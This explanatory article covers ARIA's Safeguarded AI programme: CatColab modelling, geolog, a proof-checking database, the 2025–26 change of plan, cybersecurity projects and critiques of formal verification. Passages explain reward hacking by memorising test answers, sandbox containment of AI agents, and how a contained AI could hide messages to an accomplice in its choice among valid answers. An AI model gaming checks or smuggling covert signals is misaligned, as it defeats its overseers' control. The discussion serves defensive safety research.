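A modeller can check by hand that a three-state generator matches a more detailed one, but doing the same for a national grid requires software. In February 2025 ARIA offered £14.2 million, about two thirds of what remained after the itemised budgets, to teams that would turn the mathematics into software. It expected to fund three to six teams and mainly wanted software companies. Teams working on the backend (the database and the proof checker) would have 27 months, and teams designing the user interface would have 30. After 12 months ARIA would decide which projects should continue.

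The backend teams first had to work out with the mathematicians what the software should do, and ARIA planned to judge them on this after a year. But in June 2025, when the work was due to start, the theory teams were still exploring, and nobody had written a definition of the language the programmers would implement.

The call's most concrete requirements were about proofs. The checker had to accept several existing kinds of certificate, including solver logs, neural barrier functions and proofs in Lean. It also had to accept certificates of positivity, which show that an expression can never be negative. The battery controller's proof used a simple one, writing a rate of change as a square plus a positive remainder. If a proof failed, the software should return a counterexample or a helpful error message. ARIA also considered having the backend turn each verified network into a program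 that computes exactly the function in the proof. Otherwise, rounding on a chip could make the deployed controller behave slightly differently from the verified one.

HASH leads the interface strand, according to the company's *Safeguarded AI* (2026). HASH's software combines an organisation's scattered data into a model of its processes. *Rigorous engineering for the AI frontier*, from a second company, Obsidian Systems, mentions multi-year work for ARIA on both the formal methods and the software that makes them usable. CatColab, the programme's best-documented modelling tool, is older than the call. It is a website where people build mathematical models together, and Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) announced the first version in October 2024.

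### Building a model in CatColab

A CatColab user opens a notebook in a web browser and chooses a "logic", a language for one kind of model, such as database schemas, Petri nets or causal loop diagrams. The user then adds the parts of the model one at a time, with ordinary text in between. Topos Institute's *CatColab* explains that simulations, pictures and searches are "analyses", which are kept strictly separate from the model and never change it. A user can also fill a model with data by making a "diagram". If the model is a database schema for trucks and depots, the diagram lists the actual trucks and depots.

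Each logic is based on a double theory, a small double category that works as a grammar. Its objects are the kinds of thing a model may contain, and its loose arrows are the kinds of link between them. Composition determines what kind of link a chain of links makes. In the theory of database schemas, one kind of link maps an entity to another, as when each truck has a home depot. Another kind gives an entity an attribute, such as a depot's postcode. A mapping followed by an attribute is an attribute, so the postcode of a truck's home depot is also an attribute of the truck.

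Causal loop diagrams, which show how variables push each other up or down, have an even smaller theory. It contains one kind of thing, the variable, and two kinds of link, positive and negative. Two negative links in a row make a positive one.

Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced composition with a small example of this kind. A predator-prey model has two links, a positive one from prey to predators and a negative one from predators to prey. To model grass, rabbits and foxes, a user imports this model twice with the "Instantiate" command. Rabbits are the predators in one copy and the prey in the other, so the copies share that variable. The combined model has no direct link between foxes and grass, but the grammar determines the sign of the path between them. Foxes reduce rabbits and rabbits reduce grass, so more foxes mean more grass. The loop from rabbits to foxes and back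 has one negative link, so it is negative and tends to damp changes. CatColab can search larger models for such loops.

Petri nets need a richer theory because a transition can have several inputs. The theory adds an operation that forms lists of places, so an infection is a link from the list "S, I" to the list "I, I". Theories with such operations are called modal, and the simpler ones are called discrete.

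With double theories, programmers can write the code for composition once for a whole class of languages, but Topos added support for composition in stages. The January 2026 release could compose models only in discrete theories. The March release added Petri nets, and the June release added stock-flow diagrams, which show quantities and the flows between them. Every language in CatColab now supports composition.

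### An epidemic with vaccination

The March release came with a small model that extends the epidemic example from the section on DOTS. In Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026), the user imports the standard SIR net and, without having to change it, adds a place V for vaccinated people and a transition from S to V.

Suppose 2 per cent of susceptible people get vaccinated each day, and infection and recovery have the same rates as before. Under the law of mass action, the equations are

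S′ = −0.0003SI − 0.02S,

I′ = 0.0003SI − 0.1I,

R′ = 0.1I,

V′ = 0.02S.

CatColab derives equations like these from the net and displays them, so the modeller does not have to derive them by hand and risk mistakes. Vaccination added one term to the equation for S and did not change those for I and R. Infections therefore still grow until S falls to about 333, but S reaches that level sooner. With 990 susceptible and 10 infected people, S initially falls by about 23 a day instead of 3.

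The same net can also run as a random simulation of individual people, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose one infected person joins 999 susceptible people and no one is vaccinated. The equations always predict an outbreak, because the infected person causes new infections at a rate of 0.3 a day and recovers at a rate of only 0.1 a day. In the random simulation, the infection dies out early in about a third of runs, because the first few infected people happen to recover before they infect anyone else.

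Topos Institute (2026) also describes a model checker for Petri nets, which determines whether a net can reach certain states from a given start. Unlike the two simulations, it can prove things about runs that nobody has tried. For example, the battery net from the opening section starts with two empty batteries, one charged battery and one unit of surplus power. "Charge" can fire at most once, because no more surplus arrives, and "discharge" at most twice. Listing the possibilities gives five reachable states, none with all three batteries charged. This proves that no sequence of events can lead to three charged batteries, although only for a net without probabilities. Other nets can have far too many states to list.

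### The limits of the June 2026 release

Topos Institute announced the latest version in *CatColab v0.6* (2026) on 1 June and had not posted about a newer one by early November. The version's main mathematical addition lets users write their own differential equations, as long as the right-hand sides are polynomials. Users can still model daily or yearly cycles with sine and cosine, which aren't polynomials but solve a polynomial system, since the derivative of sine is cosine and the derivative of cosine is minus sine. A user can build that system once and import it wherever a model needs it. Another new analysis draws a summary of how the user assembled a large model from its components.

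All this composition joins two models at a shared variable, place or stock. The release posts describe no way to compose models when one has to send a one-way signal to the other, as a controller does to a battery. Baez's wish to feed an infection rate from one model into another would also require this kind of composition.

The gap between CatColab and a gatekeeper is even wider. CatColab lets people write down and combine world models, the first of the gatekeeper's three components, and verifies a narrow class of claims about them. The posts don't describe a way to write a specification that limits the probability of harm, or to attach a certificate to a model and check it. The examples of credal sets and supermartingales in earlier sections have no obvious place in the notebook.

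Translation between models is also at an early stage. CatColab can turn a schema into table definitions in several SQL dialects, and Petri nets and stock-flow diagrams into equations. The June release added a connection to AlgebraicJulia, a family of packages for category-theoretic simulation, but only one trial analysis used it. Topos hopes to use the connection for models with many individual agents and for partial differential equations. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026), presented at a workshop in July, describes work on connecting the physics simulator Decapodes to CatColab. CatColab's introductory page still lists migrations, which are meant to help combine models written in different logics, as a future feature.

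*CatColab* is usable now, but the project's notes include a warning against storing anything critical or sensitive in it.

### The categorical core

CatColab is meant for people who don't know category theory. The categorical core would let programmers use categorical concepts directly in their code. Baez wrote on his blog, Azimuth, that he thought Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others would build the core.

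CatColab already runs some of Lynch's work in this direction, a type theory called DoubleTT. In DoubleTT, a whole model is a type, and a larger model can have smaller ones as its fields. One example defines a graph as a collection of vertices and a collection of edges, where each edge has a source and a target. A second type contains two graphs that must have the same vertices. For the trucks in the section on DOTS, the vertices could be the factory, port, dock and shop, with roads as the edges of one graph and ferries as the edges of the other. CatColab's "Instantiate" command relies on this mechanism.

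The other published piece is geolog, though Baez may have meant something else. Lynch (2026), in *An introduction to the geolog project*, describes it as the work of several researchers in the programme, with ambitious goals and "some controversial theses". Obsidian Systems' *Geolog Project Notes* (2026) describe a working prototype in which users write theories in geometric logic, create finite models of them, and save versions of those models much as programmers save versions of code.

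An axiom in geometric logic has the form "if this, then that", and a prohibition has the form "if this, then contradiction". Each side can use "and", "or" and "there exists", but not "for every". This restriction makes it possible to derive facts by a simple procedure called the chase, which finds an axiom whose "if" side holds and whose "then" side doesn't, adds the missing facts, and repeats.

Suppose the database records a road from the factory to the port, a ferry from the port to the dock and a road from the dock to the shop. One axiom makes the end of any road or ferry reachable from its start, and another makes reachability carry over from one leg of a journey to the next. The chase first records that the end of each leg is reachable from its start, then adds factory to dock and port to shop, and finally factory to shop. A planner that combines the answers for roads and ferries only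 once misses this last journey.

Axioms that use "there exists" are riskier because the chase may never end. If an axiom requires every truck to have a driver, the chase adds an unnamed driver for any truck that lacks one. If another requires every driver to have a supervisor who is also a driver, the chase can keep adding supervisors.

The prototype is still some way from being usable as infrastructure. An assessment hosted by Obsidian Systems describes it as a research and educational tool. It has no transactions, which databases use to make a group of changes succeed or fail together. Its Lean proofs were unfinished, and it had only toy examples of Petri nets. Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* (2026) also states that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote essentially the whole project. That hardly matters for a prototype, but everyone has to trust the checker in a finished proof store, so somebody would need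 to verify it or at least read it very carefully.

### Tokens that carry data

The programme's main example application is the coloured Petri net, in which a transition can depend on the data each token carries. A vaccine shipment's token might carry a batch number, an expiry date and the highest temperature it has reached, and the transition "deliver" might fire only if that temperature is below 8 °C.

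The coloured net needs only five places. An ordinary net could in principle model the same thing, but it would need a separate place for every combination of data. Five stages of transport, 100 batches and three temperature bands would require 1,500 places, and one more yes-or-no fact about each shipment would double that number.

CatColab's own Petri nets are ordinary ones. HASH has released Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets. The June version of CatColab can import Petrinaut files, though Topos labels this feature experimental. Ink & Switch's notebook is the other public example. These tools let people draw and simulate such nets, but proving that no warm vaccine ever reaches a patient would require the certificates and specifications that the rest of the software doesn't yet handle.

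### A database that checks proofs

In its revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA described a backend mainly for fleets of AI agents, which would write most of the models and proofs. The results might be several orders of magnitude larger than anything mathematicians had formalised. ARIA argued that existing proof software, designed for people, would not be able to handle this work.

Its first requirement is to store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files. An agent could then request every component that depends on a given relay without searching through code.

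Merging should also work on the objects and their meaning. Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts and already carries 50. One agent connects a factory that needs 40, and another, working on its own copy, connects a hospital that needs 30. Each change is acceptable by itself. A tool that merges text accepts both because they are on different lines of text, which puts 120 megawatts on the power line. ARIA wants the merge to fail and the tool to report which rule the merge would break.

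The most ambitious requirement is that a write can depend on a proof. Ordinary databases already refuse some changes, such as an order from a customer who doesn't exist. ARIA would combine such checks with proof checking in a single operation. An agent recording that a backup controller keeps the grid's frequency within its limits would also have to submit the certificate, and the database would reject the entry if the certificate failed. Every stored theorem would then be true, provided the checker and its axioms are sound. The database would store certificates and any counterexamples with the models they concern, so that agents could use both in their next attempt.

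The database shouldn't have to recheck everything when it receives new facts. This is harder when existing facts change, so the database must record the assumptions behind each proof. For example, the battery controller's certificate holds for disturbances up to 0.5. If someone raises the assumed maximum disturbance from 0.3 to 0.4, the database can keep the certificate, but at 0.6 it must withdraw the certificate and every result that relied on it.

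ARIA also wants each agent to work on its own copy and synchronise later. This partly conflicts with checking every write. A theorem in pure mathematics is true in every copy, but a rule about the combined contents, like the limit on the power line, may fail only once the copies are merged. So an agent can get a quick answer about its own copy but must treat some results as provisional until the merge.

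| ARIA's requirement | Closest public software |
|---|---|
| Structured objects | CatColab notebooks, geolog theories and models |
| Saved versions | CatColab's edit history, geolog's commits |
| Merges that name the broken rule | None apparent |
| Writes that depend on a proof | None apparent; geolog checks finite models against axioms |
| Fast parallel proof checking | None apparent |
| Separate copies that synchronise later | Automerge, the document library that CatColab uses |

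Automerge, which Ink & Switch develops, merges edits to a document's structure but doesn't account for physical limits such as how much power a line can carry. In working notes, Obsidian Systems considers how geolog might store proofs. To record that two expressions are equal, the database would keep a short code that identifies a list of rewriting steps, which anyone could rerun to check. Obsidian suggests using this to record, for example, that a certain branch of a program never runs. The notes describe design ideas, not a finished feature.

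HASH is more optimistic, and writes that software it has been building for years closely matches ARIA's list. It has released hgres, which stores typed data as a graph and records how the data changes over time, and has previewed a query language for such graphs. These could supply much of the storage. HASH mentions types, history and queries in describing them, but not proof checking, which would distinguish the database from those companies already use.

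### Evidence from users

The largest effort to involve people outside mathematics is in biopharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, a HASH team called SAILS interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. The team also built a library of supply-chain processes with mathematical models of them, and looked for where an AI with safety guarantees would help most.

In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), HASH's founder, Dei Vilkinsons, and its chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, said that company data are often messy and tend to leave out the decisions that determine how a supply chain works, because those are in the heads of experienced staff. They said a process that looks like ten steps on a chart may have 50 steps, 20 branches and several procedures for when things go wrong. Vilkinsons also said that 99 per cent accuracy isn't good enough when a hospital could run out of a drug.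 If an AI gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 90 per cent chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, but only about a 60 per cent chance of completing 50.

These findings matter for the whole programme because a proof about the ten-step chart gives no protection in the other 40 steps. They also suggest that writing down the model people have in their heads may be more work than proving things about it. Morinan said it could also take a while to discover that two people meant completely different things by "model" or "specification".

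But interviews only show that people have a problem, not that the software solves it. HASH was running pilots with companies in 2026 and said that large organisations were slow to change how they work. It has not yet published figures on costs, shortages or deliveries. Its goal for the following year was to move from technical foundations to real applications.

CatColab has had some users in public health. Baez (2025), in *ACT for Public Health*, reported that students in a computational epidemiology lab had used it to build a series of causal loop diagrams, which Nathaniel Osgood announced in June 2025. This was not a fully independent test, since Osgood wrote about CatColab on Topos's own blog the following month, but it shows that people can use the notebook for their own subject. In January 2026 Topos considered CatColab ready for serious conversations with experts in other fields about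 their needs, and planned to start with a workshop on modelling in global health.

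## The change of plan in 2025 and 2026

ARIA originally planned to pay for an AI trained to use this software. It would give one non-profit £18 million to develop AI that could write world models, find certificates and produce controllers. ARIA had offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals, but it cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the deadline.

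### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand

Dalrymple described the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably not choose a winner. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was an option, but he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

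His reason was the speed of progress at the AI companies. Every frontier model released in the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, showed the same trend over four or five models. The £18 million would have paid for skills he now expected general-purpose models to acquire anyway.

He was right about proofs about software. In a later call for proposals, ARIA cited a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications. For each one, off-the-shelf models had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automated solver, while Lean usually needs more of it spelled out, which probably explains part of the difference.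 In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 widely used open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years.

There is less evidence about the strand's other tasks. A proof about a software library starts from existing code, but HASH found that modelling a supply chain has to start from knowledge that experienced staff never wrote down. The programme also doesn't seem to have published an example of a general-purpose model producing a certified controller for a real power grid.

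With the cancellation, Dalrymple reversed part of his policy on secrecy. He had planned to keep the machine-learning work under tight security, but now hoped that frontier AI companies would train their models on the programme's open-source tools and on examples such as a verified firewall. Companies often train a model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, and the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task. For example, a model asked for a sorting program could pass three tests by storing the three answers, but this would not work if it had to prove that the program sorts every list.

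But a proof checker can't fix a bad specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Dalrymple called the arrangement a win-win, since models trained on the tools would later be better at using them. That is plausible, but such models would also be better at meeting harmful specifications, and that risk was the original reason for secrecy.

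### What happened to the theory teams

By then ARIA had also narrowed the theory strand. On 20 November 2025, while about 60 people from the programme were meeting in Edinburgh, Baez reported on Azimuth that "all but a few teams have been cut off from the main project". The main project would concentrate on DOTS, the categorical core and a set of example applications, and the other teams could do whatever they wanted. Baez said he had spoken to various people in the programme but not enough of them, and he apologised for any errors.

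The change looks much less drastic in the list of projects that ARIA published in August 2026, where 15 of the 22 theory projects are marked active and seven closed. The closed projects are those of Kammar, Zanasi, Kosoy, Yoshida, Silva and Gogioso, and the one that Master and Mihejevs led together. All seven were still listed as closed in the September version of ARIA's *Funded projects*.

The two accounts are compatible if ARIA's labels describe the status of each grant and Baez was describing who still worked on the common language. A team could lose its place in the main project but keep its funding. Only three of the 15 active projects have a leader whom Baez names in connection with the main project: Myers, Capucci and Hadzihasanovic. Abate's and Giacobbe's work on certificates and Rosas's work on world models are still active, but don't appear in Baez's summary. He says he didn't know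 all the example applications, so some of these teams may have worked on ones he didn't know about.

By contrast, ARIA closed the project that Master led with Mihejevs, but Baez expected Master to build the coloured Petri nets for the main project. A person whose grant has closed may therefore still be in the programme, and ARIA may not use the results of an active grant in its reference definition.

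ARIA gives no reasons for the closures, and none of the seven teams seems to have published an account. Some grants may have reached the end of their term, since the first phase was due to finish in September 2025. Kammar's closed project was titled "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI", but ARIA built the core around DOTS instead. Yoshida's project on communication protocols and Silva's on concurrent programs also closed, although both subjects are close to the network software that ARIA soon wanted to verify.

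ARIA had set aside about £1.9 million for a second phase of theory, in which it would concentrate on one solution. It doesn't seem to have announced a separate call or award for that phase. The money may have gone to the three-part project that Baez described, which has the same purpose. Some of it may have paid for extensions to the 15 active projects, which had outlasted the first phase by almost a year. In May 2026 ARIA described theory, software and social science together as fully funded, but gave no separate figure for theory.

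### The applications and the new director

Nine teams across the UK received funding in April 2025 to develop safety guarantees for AI in real industries, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had planned £8.4 million for a second phase but dropped it early in 2026. It let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of the best.

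Faster AI progress was again the reason, but the argument was different. Dalrymple's first plan assumed that AI companies might not make their most dangerous models openly available. If they held such models back, customers could still have used them through a gatekeeper, for example to run a power grid with a safety guarantee. The applications were meant to show that this restricted access was valuable and much less risky than an ordinary chatbot. By 2026 ARIA considered the assumption false because companies were publicly releasing models with high-risk uses. Customers who could use powerful models directly had less reason to accept a gatekeeper.

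The reasoning explains why the applications lost their original purpose. But a safe grid controller would be just as useful to a grid operator, and ARIA still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets.

Dalrymple then became the programme's technical advisor, and Ammann, who had worked on it since before its launch, succeeded him as director. She had earlier founded Principles of Intelligence, an organisation that brings together AI researchers, neuroscientists and physicists. ARIA announced that the handover would not change the contracts, funding or objectives of the teams working on theory and tools. This is consistent with Baez's account, since he had reported the narrowing of the theory strand while Dalrymple was still in charge.

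### The two theses compared

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 starts from a different problem, which is that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. ARIA gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that might take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If checking remains slow, people will either use software they can't trust or leave useful software unused.

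| | Thesis of 2024 | Thesis of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the programme reduces risk | States and companies agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Society becomes harder to damage |
| What needs a proof first | AI controllers for physical systems | Software written by AI agents |
| Which AI does the work | Models that ARIA pays to train | Whatever frontier models can do |
| First field of application | Energy, supply chains, clinical trials and similar industries | Cybersecurity |
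| Basis for a common modelling language | Mainly category theory | Category theory |

The change in the first row replaces the original theory of change. In Dalrymple's game, a player gained from restraint only if the other player also held back, so the programme depended on rivals trusting each other. ARIA now thinks international agreement on gatekeepers is unlikely to come in time. A verified firewall protects its owner whatever rivals do, so it is useful even without an agreement, but it doesn't stop anyone from building or releasing a dangerous AI.

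ARIA acknowledges that the protection also has limits. The programme's argument covers only what ARIA calls "pure cyber", attacks that work entirely by sending data to a computer. It excludes tricking an employee, exploiting a badly configured system, tampering with a supplier's product and reading secrets from a chip's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even a complete solution would leave more than half of the losses. Attackers might also switch to the other methods, although ARIA expects defenders to have more resources for dealing with them.

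The new plan also requires trust in AI in more places. AI agents are now supposed to help write models and specifications as well as proofs. A small checker can reject a bad proof, but a mistake in a model or specification may go unnoticed. ARIA wants interfaces that show people the important assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", and says the benefit from AI depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

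ARIA kept much of its mathematical ambition. It still wants a common framework in which people can write and combine many kinds of model, and it still bets on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". The framework should handle both ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty. A model's set of states need only be σ-compact, meaning that a countable list of compact pieces covers it. The number line is σ-compact because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on cover it, so a model can include a voltage without setting a maximum. Specifications can still limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

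The thesis lists *Neural Model Checking*, CatColab, and Capucci and Myers's paper on Lyapunov functions as further reading. It also keeps the combination of a main controller, a monitor and a certified backup, but as one of many later applications rather than as the way to make frontier AI safe.

The theory could also help check scientific models, such as those of the climate or the economy. ARIA now suggests checking whether the parts of such a model are consistent with each other, since nobody can prove that the whole is correct. An epidemiologist could then learn that two parts of a model assume different birth rates, even if the true rate is unknown. This approach would suit tools for composing models better than tools for proving that software is secure.

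### The cybersecurity projects

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software, and one independent "red team" to attack it. By November ARIA was backing eight research projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The case for the call rests on the success of DARPA's HACMS programme. Between 2012 and 2017, HACMS built formally verified control software for vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and expert attackers couldn't break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The obstacle was always the labour required. The seL4 microkernel, the small central part of an operating system, has 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years to verify. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.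 ARIA wants to know how far AI can reduce that labour.

Containing an AI agent is the closest of these targets to the original gatekeeper. The agent runs inside a sandbox, a closed environment that may send data only to approved addresses. A proof that no instruction inside the sandbox can open another channel holds however clever or hostile the agent is. But the agent could still send harmful advice to an approved address. The gatekeeper was supposed to use a world model to judge the effects of the AI's actions, while a sandbox only limits the channels through which the AI can act.

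Android shows the advantage of shared code. A team that verifies one widely used component protects every phone that runs it from the kind of bug the proof rules out. But the proof has to cover the version that phones run, so the team has to update it whenever the code changes.

ARIA's call describes its example targets in more detail, and one of them shows what such a proof involves. WireGuard is software that creates encrypted private connections over the internet. Each device has a list of keys belonging to the devices it will talk to, and a "control plane" decides which keys go on which lists. The proof would cover the control plane and take WireGuard's encryption as given. Write K(d, e) if device d has the key of device e. A simple security rule is

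K(d, e) implies that d and e are both enrolled and that policy lets them connect.

To prove that the rule always holds, one checks that it holds at the start and that no operation can break it. At the start no device has any keys, so the rule holds. Enrolling a device adds no keys, so it can't break the rule. The operation that hands out keys first checks enrolment and policy, so it can't either.

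Mistakes are likely in revocation. Suppose someone steals an engineer's laptop, and the control plane removes it from the enrolled devices and deletes its list of keys. The proof fails at this step because a substation may still have the laptop's key after the laptop is no longer enrolled. If the thief has kept a copy of the laptop's settings, the substation will still accept the connection. Revocation must therefore also delete the laptop's key from every other device. Policy changes need the same treatment. Once every operation preserves the rule, the rule holds after any sequence of operations, including sequences nobody has tested.

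Even then, the proof assumes that revocation is instantaneous, but a substation that is offline when the order goes out keeps the old key until it reconnects. The specification has to account for this, perhaps by making every key expire after an hour. An author who overlooked it could prove a true theorem about an insecure system, which is why ARIA wants a red team. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

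In the WireGuard argument, as in the barrier certificate for the battery controller, no step can leave the safe set. But the WireGuard argument needs no probabilities, credal sets or double categories, and existing proof assistants can check it. Other researchers have already used the verification tools Owl and Tamarin to prove properties of WireGuard's encryption protocol. ARIA's other detailed example, the part of a remote-login (SSH) server that handles strangers' messages, would require a proof that no sequence of bytes lets an unauthorised person in. That is a much bigger job because the server does many things at once, but established verification methods apply there too.

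The call doesn't require teams to use DOTS, CatColab or geolog. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann told applicants to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". ARIA ruled out projects that would only produce tools, and separated the two halves of the programme. The theory and software teams try to extend what people can model and verify, while the cybersecurity teams find out how much is possible now. Most cybersecurity teams will probably use existing proof assistants, because they have about fifteen months and the programme's own proof database isn't ready.

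This makes sense for the cybersecurity teams but creates a problem for the mathematicians. In the 2026 thesis, ARIA defines success as applications that work on important systems, together with a toolkit "that makes those demonstrations possible". If the applications succeed with Lean and Dafny, they will show that AI can verify important software, but not whether the new mathematics was needed.

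The balance of funding has also changed. The 21 theory grants on ARIA's procurement list came to £5.26 million in total, while the eight cybersecurity projects average £2.75 million each. ARIA expects each blue team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, so over seven cycles a team could spend about half of an average cybersecurity grant on it.

ARIA wrote in May that it was moving the £18 million from machine learning into the tools, but less than that appears to have reached them. The £18 million and the £8.4 million freed by dropping the applications phase add up to £26.4 million, and cybersecurity takes £22 million. If the programme's total is still £59 million and ARIA's other plans haven't changed, only about £4.4 million is left for extra work on the tools.

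The argument that ended the machine-learning strand may also apply to cybersecurity. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries appeared in October 2026, less than two months after the first of ARIA's projects were due to start. If AI companies will verify common software anyway, public money adds most where they have little reason to work, such as on old equipment in water plants, or where independent attacks on the result are useful. ARIA favours components that operators can add to old systems, and it judges teams partly on whether anyone will adopt their work. It also wants teams to verify proof checkers, which matters more as AI searches harder for proofs, because a checker that accepts a proof of 0 = 1 can be made to accept a proof of anything.

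The physical and scientific systems that most need the programme's mathematics come later in Ammann's plan. ARIA hasn't decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, and the programme closes at the end of that year.

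## Can the approach reach frontier AI systems?

The answer depends on what someone wants to prove. The most ambitious aim is to prove that a frontier model is itself safe, whatever people ask it to do. A more modest plan is to have the model design a smaller controller, for a power grid or a supply chain, and prove only the controller safe. The model could also write ordinary software, with a proof that the software meets its specification. Critics have mostly attacked the claim about the model, and defenders have mostly answered with examples of controllers and software, so the two sides are often arguing about different claims.

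Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) names Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive critiques. Ammann doesn't propose to prove a frontier model safe. She considers natural language too open for anyone to formally specify a safe chatbot, and she leaves a model's goals and intentions to other research. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agreed in a comment on her post that the methods for verifying small neural networks are unlikely to be practical for transformers.

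They want containment. Ammann has in mind AI that could manipulate people, copy itself out of a laboratory or do its own research, but couldn't discover new physics just by computing. People would communicate with it only through a gatekeeper.

Even a correct answer could contain a hidden message. Suppose a grid operator asks for an order in which to carry out ten repairs, and all 3,628,800 possible orders meet the specification. By choosing among them, the AI could send an accomplice any four-letter word. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. For example, the operator might ask for the cheapest order, with ties broken alphabetically. The AI can then only answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But the answers to a thousand such questions could still leak a thousand bits, and proving that an order is the cheapest is much harder than proving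 that it is acceptable.

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took shape and was offered co-authorship, but he doesn't believe the paper's core claims. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but present or near-future AI when arguing that it is important, though he admitted that these were often different advocates. The mismatch is still real, because certifying a battery controller doesn't make a chatbot safe.

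### Software

The evidence has changed most for software. The seL4 microkernel and DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that verification works, but it took a lot of labour. Anthropic puts the effort for seL4 at 20 person-years, while ARIA's cybersecurity call gives 27. Dickson accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, but expected it to give major help against serious AI threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all. Ammann expected help much sooner, noting that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematics problems for proof assistants, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent within a year.

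Ammann was right about software. The October 2026 project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large amounts of varied data to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a claim about every possible input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved such claims for 239 test programs across 123 libraries in a few weeks, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. Each proof shows that a compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test.

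The proofs assume that each program runs in a single thread with a fixed memory budget, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. They cover only the functions that the tests call, and Claude could not prove some of the targets. Not crashing is also a modest requirement, since an image library that decoded every picture upside down could meet it. The seL4 team proved a much stronger property, that their kernel does what its specification requires. Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years therefore exaggerates the gain, though the gain must still be very large.

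Other groups soon went beyond some of these limits. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presented a proof that covers a Linux process running a program from start to finish on x86, an instruction set that is harder to model than RISC-V and much more widely used. Eleven days later, in *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the machine code of the library behind the Signal messaging protocol. They proved more than the absence of crashes, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.

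DeepMind's system is structured much like Dalrymple's gatekeeper. People guide an agent that writes the specification, other agents search for proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's small core verifies it against the approved specification. This works for software because the model of the world doesn't need to cover anything beyond the chip and the operating system.

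### A proof covers only its model

Dickson's main objection is that mathematicians prove things about symbols, while harm happens in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the lander's software. The proof didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none guarantees that its cars won't crash.

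Dickson's hardest case is proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be just as hard to get, because Google's map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds thought such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

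But safety seldom requires a precise prediction. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, pointed out that a specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. A model can also be true without being exact. In Ammann's example, it might predict only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees. The credal sets and other sets of models in earlier sections allow this kind of imprecision.

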